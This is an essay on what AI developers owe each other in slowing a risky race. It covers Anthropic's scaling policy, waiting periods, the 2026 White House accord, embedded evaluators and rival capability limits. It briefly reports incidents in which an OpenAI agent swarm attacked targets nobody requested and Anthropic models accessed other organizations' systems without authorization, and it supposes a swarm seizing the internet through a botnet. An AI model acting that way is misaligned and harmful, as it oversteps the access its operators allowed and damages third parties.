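Karnein's point is even stronger when the people who might have to do more are also creating the danger. Murphy's principle limits what we must give up to help others, but a similar limit probably doesn't apply to endangering them. A driver with the right of way must still brake when another driver runs a red light, even though the other driver should have stopped. Likewise, a 0.2% risk may be acceptable when each of the five developers runs it and the total is just under 1%, but it is harder to defend when the total is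 1.3%, whoever is to blame for the excess.

Making up for others soon becomes very expensive, though:

| Developers that refuse to cut from 0.5% | Total if the rest cut to 0.2% | What each of the rest must cut to for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 1.3% | about 0.12% |
| Two | about 1.6% | almost zero |
| Three | about 1.9% | No cut would be enough |

It also rewards refusal, because if developers know the careful ones will always make up the difference, each would rather be the one that refuses. The four could reasonably cut to 0.12% for a while to protect the public, but they should demand that the fifth do its part and should not promise to cover for it indefinitely.

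### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* presents a well-known puzzle about how much a duty should depend on what people will actually do. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review, even though he could. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone almost as good.

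Possibilists think the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he could do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to decline, because of what he would do if he accepted. Both answers have a problem. Under possibilism, he ought to take a step that leads to the worst outcome, and under actualism, he avoids a duty because of his own laziness. Jackson and Pargetter soften the actualist answer by saying that he ought to accept *and write*, but they deny that this implies he ought to accept.

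The puzzle isn't directly about a rival's refusal, because possibilists idealize only what the agent itself could do and take what others will do as given. If B is going to race and A can't change that, possibilists and actualists can both tell A to plan around it.

The puzzle does matter for the developers as a group. Perhaps the five ought to agree on a joint cut and carry it out. But for an actualist, at least, it doesn't follow that they ought to sign the agreement if several of them would break it halfway through. A broken agreement could leave them worse off than none, because those that kept it would have fallen behind those that didn't.

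It also matters for any company that joins the race so that it can hold back at the critical moment. The best course is to join and then hold back, the next best is to stay out, and the worst is to join, speed everybody up and then fail to hold back. An actualist would want to know what the company will actually do once it has investors to satisfy and rivals close behind. Its record of keeping earlier promises is evidence of that.

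Douglas Portmore defends a position between the two, on which an agent ought to do the best it can now ensure. If the professor could make himself write by paying the editor a large enough deposit, he ought to accept the invitation and pay the deposit. Similarly, on this view, a company that expects its resolve to weaken should bind itself while it still can, for example by giving an outside body the power to stop its training runs.

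### Building because rivals will

Many people who worry about AI work at companies that build it, and they often justify this by saying others will build it anyway. A comment by RogerDearnaley on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) puts numbers on the argument. Suppose a developer thinks a good outcome is about 80% likely if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% likely if somebody else does. Then, by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This is the individualist's reasoning from earlier, and it is valid if the numbers are right and the only choice is who builds powerful AI quickly.

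Amodei gives a more ambitious version. He says Anthropic's founders wanted to reduce the risk from everybody's models as well as their own, through a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Good practices also attract staff. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

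He admits to "a real tension" in this strategy. It works better for the leading company, which has more influence in getting the others to improve, but being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote he adds that a company can have some of this influence without leading.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both admissions to argue that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety. He believes the best safety practices in the industry are still far from adequate. If he is right, the improvement in safety does not justify encouraging the race, especially when a company could set the same safety example from second place.

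The running example shows how much influence a careful developer needs. Suppose four developers each run a 0.5% risk, for a total of about 2.0%, and a fifth joins them at 0.2%. If the others don't change, the total rises to about 2.2%. The newcomer lowers the total only if its influence brings each of the others below about 0.45%. If its arrival also makes them hurry, adding 0.1 percentage points to each one's risk, its influence has to cut each one's risk by three times as much. Lowering the total would be easier if the newcomer took customers and staff from a careless developer, which then did less.

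Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The recruiting story is good evidence that companies copy each other's practices, but not that the copying outweighs the acceleration, which is much harder to measure.

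### When every developer makes the same argument

The main weakness of this reasoning is that every developer can use it at once, and each new company founded on it gives the others another rival to worry about. In a 2015 email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two helped found OpenAI that year. Six years later, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, also intending it to be the careful developer.

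Suppose each of the five developers believes it is more careful than the other four. At most one of them is right. The rest are adding to the danger while believing they reduce it, and they may be just as confident as the one that is right. A company's confidence in its own care is therefore weak evidence that it is more careful than the others. Outside evaluators who can compare several companies can judge this better.

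Even a company that really is the most careful treats its rivals' work as fixed, when those rivals may be building only because they expect others to build anyway. If so, that expectation is true only because the companies all share it. Like Chant's gunmen, the companies may each have an excuse that doesn't cover what they do together.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described the same problem. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

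None of this shows that the most careful company should stop alone, which might make things worse if the others carried on. But a company that builds only because its rivals will should want them to hold back, and should be willing to slow down if they do. If it would keep racing after every rival had offered to slow down, it has some other reason for building. By this test, Amodei's support for laws that would slow Anthropic along with everyone else counts in his favour. His view that a full stop is "both infeasible and undesirable" makes the test harder to apply, because part of his reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and Chinese laboratories could say much the same about American ones.

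### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Some developers take their rivals' behaviour into account in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development under some conditions, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

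Anthropic's old policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

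An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. It calls a model highly capable if the model crosses a threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
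| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, and delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

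These commitments leave out a close race against careless rivals, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. Anthropic could defend the omission with the two-developer example, but the policy contains no estimate of how much more risk a rival would take if Anthropic slowed down.

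The first commitment may soon matter. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that, according to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold, and that both statements could be true. METR, an independent evaluator, had already found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July had crossed the threshold. But the commitment to delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is unlikely to have that evidence.

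Another clause covers marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for arguing that its models add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' systems "unavoidably" pose. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

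These requirements are sensible, particularly the one about encouraging regulation, because the company would have to try to change the situation it uses as a justification. But all five developers in the running example could still make this argument, even though together they could avoid most of the risk that each calls unavoidable.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific. It presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that the company's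 own adoption of them may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. Later versions of both documents may differ.

OpenAI's requirement to remain safer than the careless developer would give little protection if every developer used it. Suppose one of the five refuses to cut its risk and stays at 0.5%, while the others are at 0.2%. If those four all relaxed to 0.45%, each would still be safer than the one that refused and would add only about 0.25 percentage points, but the total risk would rise from 1.3% to about 2.3%. A company applying the clause should therefore ask what would happen if every other developer relaxed as well.

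According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think its change broke its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change replies that earlier versions had always said the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The same person accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. As with Professor Procrastinate, an actualist would say that if Anthropic was never going to pause alone, it should not have let people think it would. But a possibilist could fairly add that Anthropic was able to keep the promise people thought it had made.

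### Six weeks and fourteen days

In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's filing to go public as meaning that it wouldn't slow down alone. But on 30 November, Amodei announced a small slowdown. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

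Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay slowed the company. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay announced so publicly.

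Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project has estimated what these measures would achieve. It uses a model of how AI speeds up AI research to work out how much later various milestones would arrive under a given policy. The estimates are uncertain, and the group reports medians from wide ranges of results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's own figures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

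| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate assumes that the company continues its research during the delay. The company could then use its new discoveries when training starts, so it would lose little of the six weeks.

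The waiting periods have limited effects for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers who can't use the newest model carry on with the best one already in use, which is only slightly worse. A delay of 37 days is about a tenth of a year, and they point out that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide "an extra year or two".

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe thing to do is stop. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer. His comparison assumes that stopping makes the driver safe, as it would for a lone driver, but a developer that stops is still in danger from the others.

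### What a developer can do alone

These estimates are about time, so they don't directly show how much safer anyone is. Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could lower the risk from its next model even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Anthropic may have usefully cut its own risk, but it has hardly given the other developers more time to cut theirs.

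A leading company took steps alone without waiting for an agreement, so others can't say that competition makes every such step impossible. This counts against the view that a developer owes nothing until enough others act. It is too early to tell whether rivals will slow down in response or try to overtake it.

The evidence also counts against expecting one developer to make up for the rest. If six weeks of one company's training time yields two or three days, no plausible sacrifice by that company could gain the year or two that Amodei wanted. Even if it stopped altogether, its rivals would keep working.

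Murphy's idea of a fair share is a useful way to judge the 14 days. If Amodei is right about what the law should require, Anthropic's share when everyone complies is a wait of at least 60 days. Murphy doesn't let people do less than their share just because others do, but only if doing more would no longer help. To justify 14 days, Anthropic would therefore need to argue that waiting longer on its own would do more harm than good. That could be true of 60 days for every new model, because its lead over American rivals is only a few months and the waits might use it up. It is less obviously true of 30 days. Calling the 14 days an experiment and a first small step explains why the wait is short now, but doesn't justify keeping it that short.

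What a developer owes seems to depend on the kind of measure. When a measure lowers a developer's own risk without making its rivals more dangerous, the developer should take it regardless of what they do. Better protection of model weights is an example, since it also makes them harder for a careless rival to steal. When a measure would give up a lead to less careful companies, the developer may wait for them to act too, but then it should say exactly what it is waiting for. Anthropic could promise to extend its wait from 14 days to 60 as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted a 60-day wait, if antitrust law allows such an offer. Its rivals would know what they had to do, and everyone else could see whether they had done it. The conditions in Anthropic's current policy are much vaguer, because only Anthropic decides whether it has strong enough evidence about its competitors.

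## What starting coordination requires, and how far developers got in 2026

The duty to start coordination is a developer's duty to take early steps, such as signalling willingness or proposing terms, while its rivals are still racing. For example, a developer might offer to wait 60 days if OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same. It would have to make the offer before knowing how they will respond, and the offer is useful only if they believe it and have some way to accept.

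### The problem of being believed

Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, explains why these steps matter with an example that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters can each go after stags or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch rabbits alone. Both care about their combined wellbeing, which depends on what they choose:

| | The other hunts stags | The other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
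| You hunt stags | 10 | 3 |
| You hunt rabbits | 3 | 6 |

A hunter who expects the other to chase rabbits should chase rabbits too, so they can end up with 6 when they could have had 10. The two racing developers are stuck in the same way. Parfit would expect both hunters to aim for the obvious best outcome. With these values, a hunter should hunt stags if there is more than a 30% chance that the other will too. (Collins puts the figure at about 41%, but the values in her table give 30%.) Collins replies that a hunter sometimes has good reason to think the chance is lower.

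Regan's theory requires each agent to find out who is willing to co-operate. He says that how they find out "simply does not matter, in theory", but that it may matter a great deal in practice. Collins thinks this leaves out the pressing problem, because each agent has to recognize willing partners and also get them to recognize that it is willing. She concludes that people who want the best result have reason to signal their willingness to co-operate, even when something else would do more immediate good.

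She says signals should be "persistent, consistent, and insistent". Someone who posts that they will push for change if everyone else does, and then carries on as before until others post the same, has not done enough. Conduct matters too, because others have no reason to invite a hunter on a stag hunt if they see him chasing rabbits.

A simple calculation supports her. Each of the two developers, A and B, should be careful if it thinks the chance that the other will be careful is above 12.5%. Suppose B puts A's chance at 10%. If A would publish a statement in favour of caution whatever it planned to do, B learns nothing from the statement and should keep racing. Suppose instead that A lets inspectors into its offices, and B thinks there is a 90% chance that a developer that meant to be careful would do this, but only a 30% chance that one that meant to race would. B should then raise its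 estimate to 25%, which is high enough for B to be careful.

Collins considers the objection that catching rabbits can help with a later stag hunt, for instance if a hunter feeds them to a sick companion who then recovers. She replies that the companion will conclude that the hunter hunts rabbits, and will plan accordingly. Anthropic's Race to the Top has a similar weakness, because the rivals Anthropic hopes to influence also see it racing against them.

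### From a signal to a body that can decide

The easiest step a developer can take to start coordination is to signal that it is willing to coordinate. This requires someone who can speak for the company to say so, and the company to act consistently with that statement.

The developer should also propose terms that cover what the companies would limit, by how much, how they would measure it, who has to join and when the limit would end. Without terms, five companies could all declare that AI is advancing too fast and still have nothing to agree to. Even a bad proposal is useful, because rivals can object to it and suggest something better.

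A further step is to offer a commitment that takes effect once enough others match it. Suppose that A, one of the five identical developers, cuts its risk to 0.2% unconditionally. B has promised to cut once one other developer has, C once two have, D once three have, and E once all four have:

| Developers that have cut | Total risk | Who cuts next |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2.5% | A |
| A | about 2.2% | B |
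| A and B | about 1.9% | C |
| A, B and C | about 1.6% | D |
| A, B, C and D | about 1.3% | E |
| All five | just under 1% | |

If A also waited for another developer, nobody would cut, and if C waited for three others, the process would stop at 1.9%. Developers that publish their conditions can see which company's condition would stop the process and concentrate on persuading that company.

These commitments depend on verification. A promise to cut once three others have cut does little good if nobody can tell whether those three have, so a developer should let outsiders check its conduct. It should also help build a body that can decide questions the terms didn't foresee, and agree to accept that body's decisions even when it dislikes them.

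The order of these steps can vary. For example, a developer could invite inspectors before anyone has proposed terms. A developer can do its part of each step without waiting for a rival, so a rival's silence is a poor excuse for not starting.

### Who should go first?

Somebody has to be A, and there are several grounds for choosing who. Collins says states and other powerful group agents have duties because they have caused harm, benefited from injustice, made promises and are able to help. Most of these grounds also apply to AI developers, and a developer's market position matters too.

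The size of a developer's contribution to the danger is the most intuitive ground. If the large developer in the earlier example cut its risk from 1.1% to 0.2%, the total would fall by about 0.9 percentage points, six times as much as if a small developer cut its risk from 0.35% to 0.2%. But contributions are hard to compare in practice. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers had incidents too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta had disclosed an incident. Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

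A careful developer whose leaders the others trust may be better able to start talks than a careless one that contributes more to the danger.

If responsibility falls on those who benefit, it also falls on the developers' investors and chip suppliers such as Nvidia. But benefiting seems a better reason to make them share the cost of a slowdown than to expect them to propose coordination first.

The market leader has the most influence over its rivals, as Amodei says, and it can give up some of its lead, whereas a company in last place that proposes a slowdown will look as if it wants time to catch up. But freezing everybody's progress would preserve the leader's lead. Its proposal is more convincing if the terms require it to give up something that its rivals don't. For example, a waiting period could apply only to models that advance the frontier.

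These grounds conflict mainly over demanding steps. Saying what it would agree to, or letting evaluators in, burdens a company little compared with the danger, so each developer owes those steps now, even if another contributes more to the risk. With more demanding cuts, the company that goes first need not bear the largest burden in the end. A leader could cut first because its example has the most influence, on the understanding that larger contributors would make deeper cuts later.

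### The July letter

The first big public signal of 2026 came on 28 July, when employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

The employees could not commit their companies to anything, so the letter was not a signal from the developers. But Collins argues that members of a group agent have duties to use their roles to move it towards what it ought to do. This can mean challenging the group, for instance by joining a picket line even if the employer won't listen. She compares such members to good attitudes in a person who acts badly, such as Huckleberry Finn's respect for his enslaved friend Jim, which we can admire even when Huck acts against it. On this view, an employee who publicly asks for a slowdown has done something right even if the company ignores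 the request.

The letter may also have made it easier for companies to signal later, because a chief executive who called for pacing could expect support from at least some staff.

### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that the OpenAI incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same flaws could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

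His plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first step.

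*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three other AI leaders responded within hours to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for an industry-wide slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

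These brief endorsements were weak signals by Collins's standard. The antitrust lawsuit that followed shows that even a brief endorsement can prove expensive, but the expense makes the endorsements more convincing only if the executives expected it.

After that Saturday's endorsements, each company could still doubt its rivals' sincerity, but it could no longer plausibly say that it had no reason to think they would consider a joint slowdown. On Schwenkenbecher's account, a developer with reason to think the others might help must work towards a joint solution, or at least find out whether they meant what they said.

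Altman soon added, more specifically, that embedded evaluators were a "great idea" and that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI also put off going public that year, saying it had safety work to do. The delay looks like less of a sacrifice given that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding later that month.

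### The challenge from David Sacks

Late that night David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an attempt to influence the election. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own interests.

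The challenge is fair for steps a company can take alone, since it doesn't need a law to admit evaluators, publish terms or improve its security. Anthropic later took such a step when it delayed training its next model, although this probably had little effect on the timing of dangerous capabilities.

Sacks's test is a less fair measure of everything Amodei proposed. A company that refuses to slow down alone might be insincere, or it might think its rivals would take more risk if it slowed down, as in the two-developer example. Both kinds of company would fail the test. An offer to slow down by a stated amount if named rivals did the same would separate them better, because only the sincere company would want its rivals to accept.

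### What the accord asks of each company

Seventeen days after the essay, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

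- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports

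The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

A public promise can be "morally binding" on a company. Collins counts promises among the sources of a group agent's duties, and a company can do wrong by breaking one even if no court would enforce it. But the six companies promised only to carry out separate duties. The accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Deutscher (2026), *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The five developers in the running example could all keep that promise and still leave the total risk at 2.5%.

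Deutscher also reports that several of the practices were already in place at the companies that signed, so the accord asked for less change than its four layers suggest. Its main contribution to coordination is the regular meetings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Amodei's description is more accurate if the aim is an acceptable total risk, because the four layers don't limit how fast the companies advance or how much risk they create together.

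### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies made more progress on verification. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from the evaluator METR had employee-like access to the company. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently but work within agreed scopes, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

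This is a better signal than an endorsement, because a company that planned to break its safety commitments would have more to fear from evaluators in its offices. It also provides the inside verification that a later agreement would need. For example, if developers had to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, somebody inside the company would have to confirm that they had waited.

So far, though, the evaluators have no joint limit to check. They can tell the public whether Anthropic and OpenAI each follow their own policies. METR works inside both companies, so it might be able to help estimate their combined risk, if both let it use what it learns. That would be a modest way for the companies to begin treating the total as a shared problem, and it would take fairly little effort.

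### Competing proposals in November

The companies then began to propose terms. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that the industry adopt limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported the suggestion the next day.

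On 30 November, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI each published a fuller proposal. Amodei wanted a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development. Altman and Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved.

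Amodei's fourth element limits how fast AI improves, and OpenAI's plan limits how capable it may become before the safeguards are ready. A speed limit alone would still let AI eventually reach capabilities that nobody knows how to control. A ceiling would prevent that but wouldn't stop companies from racing towards it, so the two proposals could work together. Each company could have endorsed the other's proposal as well as publishing its own. Collins says that signalling willingness often means joining causes that others are already pursuing. A developer that only ever supports its own plan gives rivals some reason to doubt that it wants an agreement.

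Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and surrender humanity's control over its future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Almost any company would be willing to say this, because it doesn't settle who decides when a system threatens human control. The proposal's capability limits matter more, because others could check them if everyone agreed on a measure.

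Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's results on OpenAI's suggested measure, but argued that the two companies' figures weren't comparable because each tests its models on its own private code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A shared limit would then mean something different at each company. The five developers would have the same problem if each promised to cut its risk to 0.2% but measured it in its own way.

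Kaplan's other, more serious objection is that the measure captures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. If an agreement limited nothing else, laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful results, and Kaplan warns that this may be more dangerous. As evidence, he cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which score almost the same on text prediction but 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. Nearly all of that difference must come from what happened after pretraining.

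His reply is a good model for responding to proposed terms because it supplies data, identifies what is wrong with the measure and raises outside evaluators as another way to check. Kaplan also offered to collaborate. The companies moved from general agreement in September to arguing about a particular measure by December, which is real progress, though they were still far from agreeing on it.

No developer seems yet to have made an offer that takes effect once named rivals match it and an agreed evaluator confirms that they have. Anthropic's policy of matching careful competitors comes close but is less definite.

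### Are the developers still an unorganized group?

The developers now talk to each other, have signed a document together and plan to keep meeting. Whether this makes them an organized group depends on whether they have a procedure for deciding together. Collins says such a procedure must take in different reasons from those any one member would use, and process them by a different method. A vote would do both. An organized group also gives its members roles that together are enough to carry out its decisions.

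The accord doesn't appear to meet this test on anything that affects the total risk. Nobody has announced a rule for settling disagreements at the meetings, or a duty for companies to follow standards they opposed. The accord gives every company the same four layers to build, but it doesn't divide a joint task among the companies.

The meetings could make the six companies a group agent without much formality, because Collins's conditions are easy to satisfy. If the companies talked until they agreed on a testing standard, and each then regarded the matter as settled, they would arguably be a group agent for setting that standard. They would still be unorganized about how fast to train new models. A good test of group agency will be whether a company ever adopts a standard it argued against.

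It is also doubtful that they share a goal, which they would need to count as a coalition rather than a combination, the loosest of Collins's three kinds of group. Trump saw "a lot of commonality" among the technology leaders, but The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports differences among them over the scale of the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the basic idea was to give the American people and the companies' customers confidence that the technology works as intended. If each company mainly wants customers to trust its own products, the companies have separate goals, like two tennis players who each want to win.

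Amodei, Altman and Hassabis more plausibly share the goal of slowing down, because all three have publicly endorsed it. It is less clear whether each is disposed to work with the others towards it, but they have given each other more reason to think so than they had in the summer. The leading companies may therefore be turning from a combination into a coalition on pacing. If they become one, Collins's view would allow each to presume that the others will do their part in the best plan, provided they also come to agree on what that plan is.

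The developers also have an older joint institution, the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic formed in July 2023 with the shared goal of promoting safety research and good practice. The Forum can presumably make decisions as an organization, so it may well be a group agent. But that doesn't make its members an organized group for every purpose, just as running a book club together doesn't organize neighbours to protect their street from floods. There is no public sign that members have let the Forum decide how much risk each may run or how fast each may train its models.

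The Forum's founders also differed from the companies that signed the accord. Microsoft helped found the Forum but didn't sign, while Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed but were not founders. A body managing the total risk would first have to settle its membership.

The government might supply a decision procedure instead. After the accord, Trump said the White House was considering a ten-person committee on AI safety. If such a committee could set limits for all the developers, they wouldn't need to become a group agent themselves, but without that power it would only give them another forum for discussion.

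In early December 2026, the developers were therefore still an unorganized group when it came to keeping the total risk acceptable. But they can no longer say they have had no opportunity to organize, and a company that sends people to regular meetings could propose a decision procedure at the next one.

### Who may set the pace?

So far the argument has assumed that it would be good for developers to organize. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks developers are the wrong people to make these decisions and should not shape their own regulation, even if their leaders mean well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and that his three steps could be good ideas. But he says that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he describes as currently winning the AI race, and that the company can revise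 them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can work without government backing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it and the fines for disobedience can be severe. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the developer's employees earn may eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud, more than modern bank supervision.

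His criticism of voluntary evaluation is strong, and the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced only partly address it. METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, which a captured auditor would not do, but no law obliges either company to keep its evaluators. The evaluators make deception harder, but they can't stop a company that decides to go ahead anyway.

The objection that developers lack authority applies less to reducing risk than to deciding how much risk is acceptable. A company usually needs nobody's permission to be safer than the law requires, and if the five developers cut their risks to 0.2% each, they would impose less danger on the public. But they have no authority to declare the remaining 1% acceptable, since most of the people who would bear that risk had no say in it. Slowing down to reduce risk also delays benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major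 diseases within five to ten years, and a patient who would otherwise have lived to see a cure has a stake in the pace too. This is another reason for a public body to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much delay is worthwhile.

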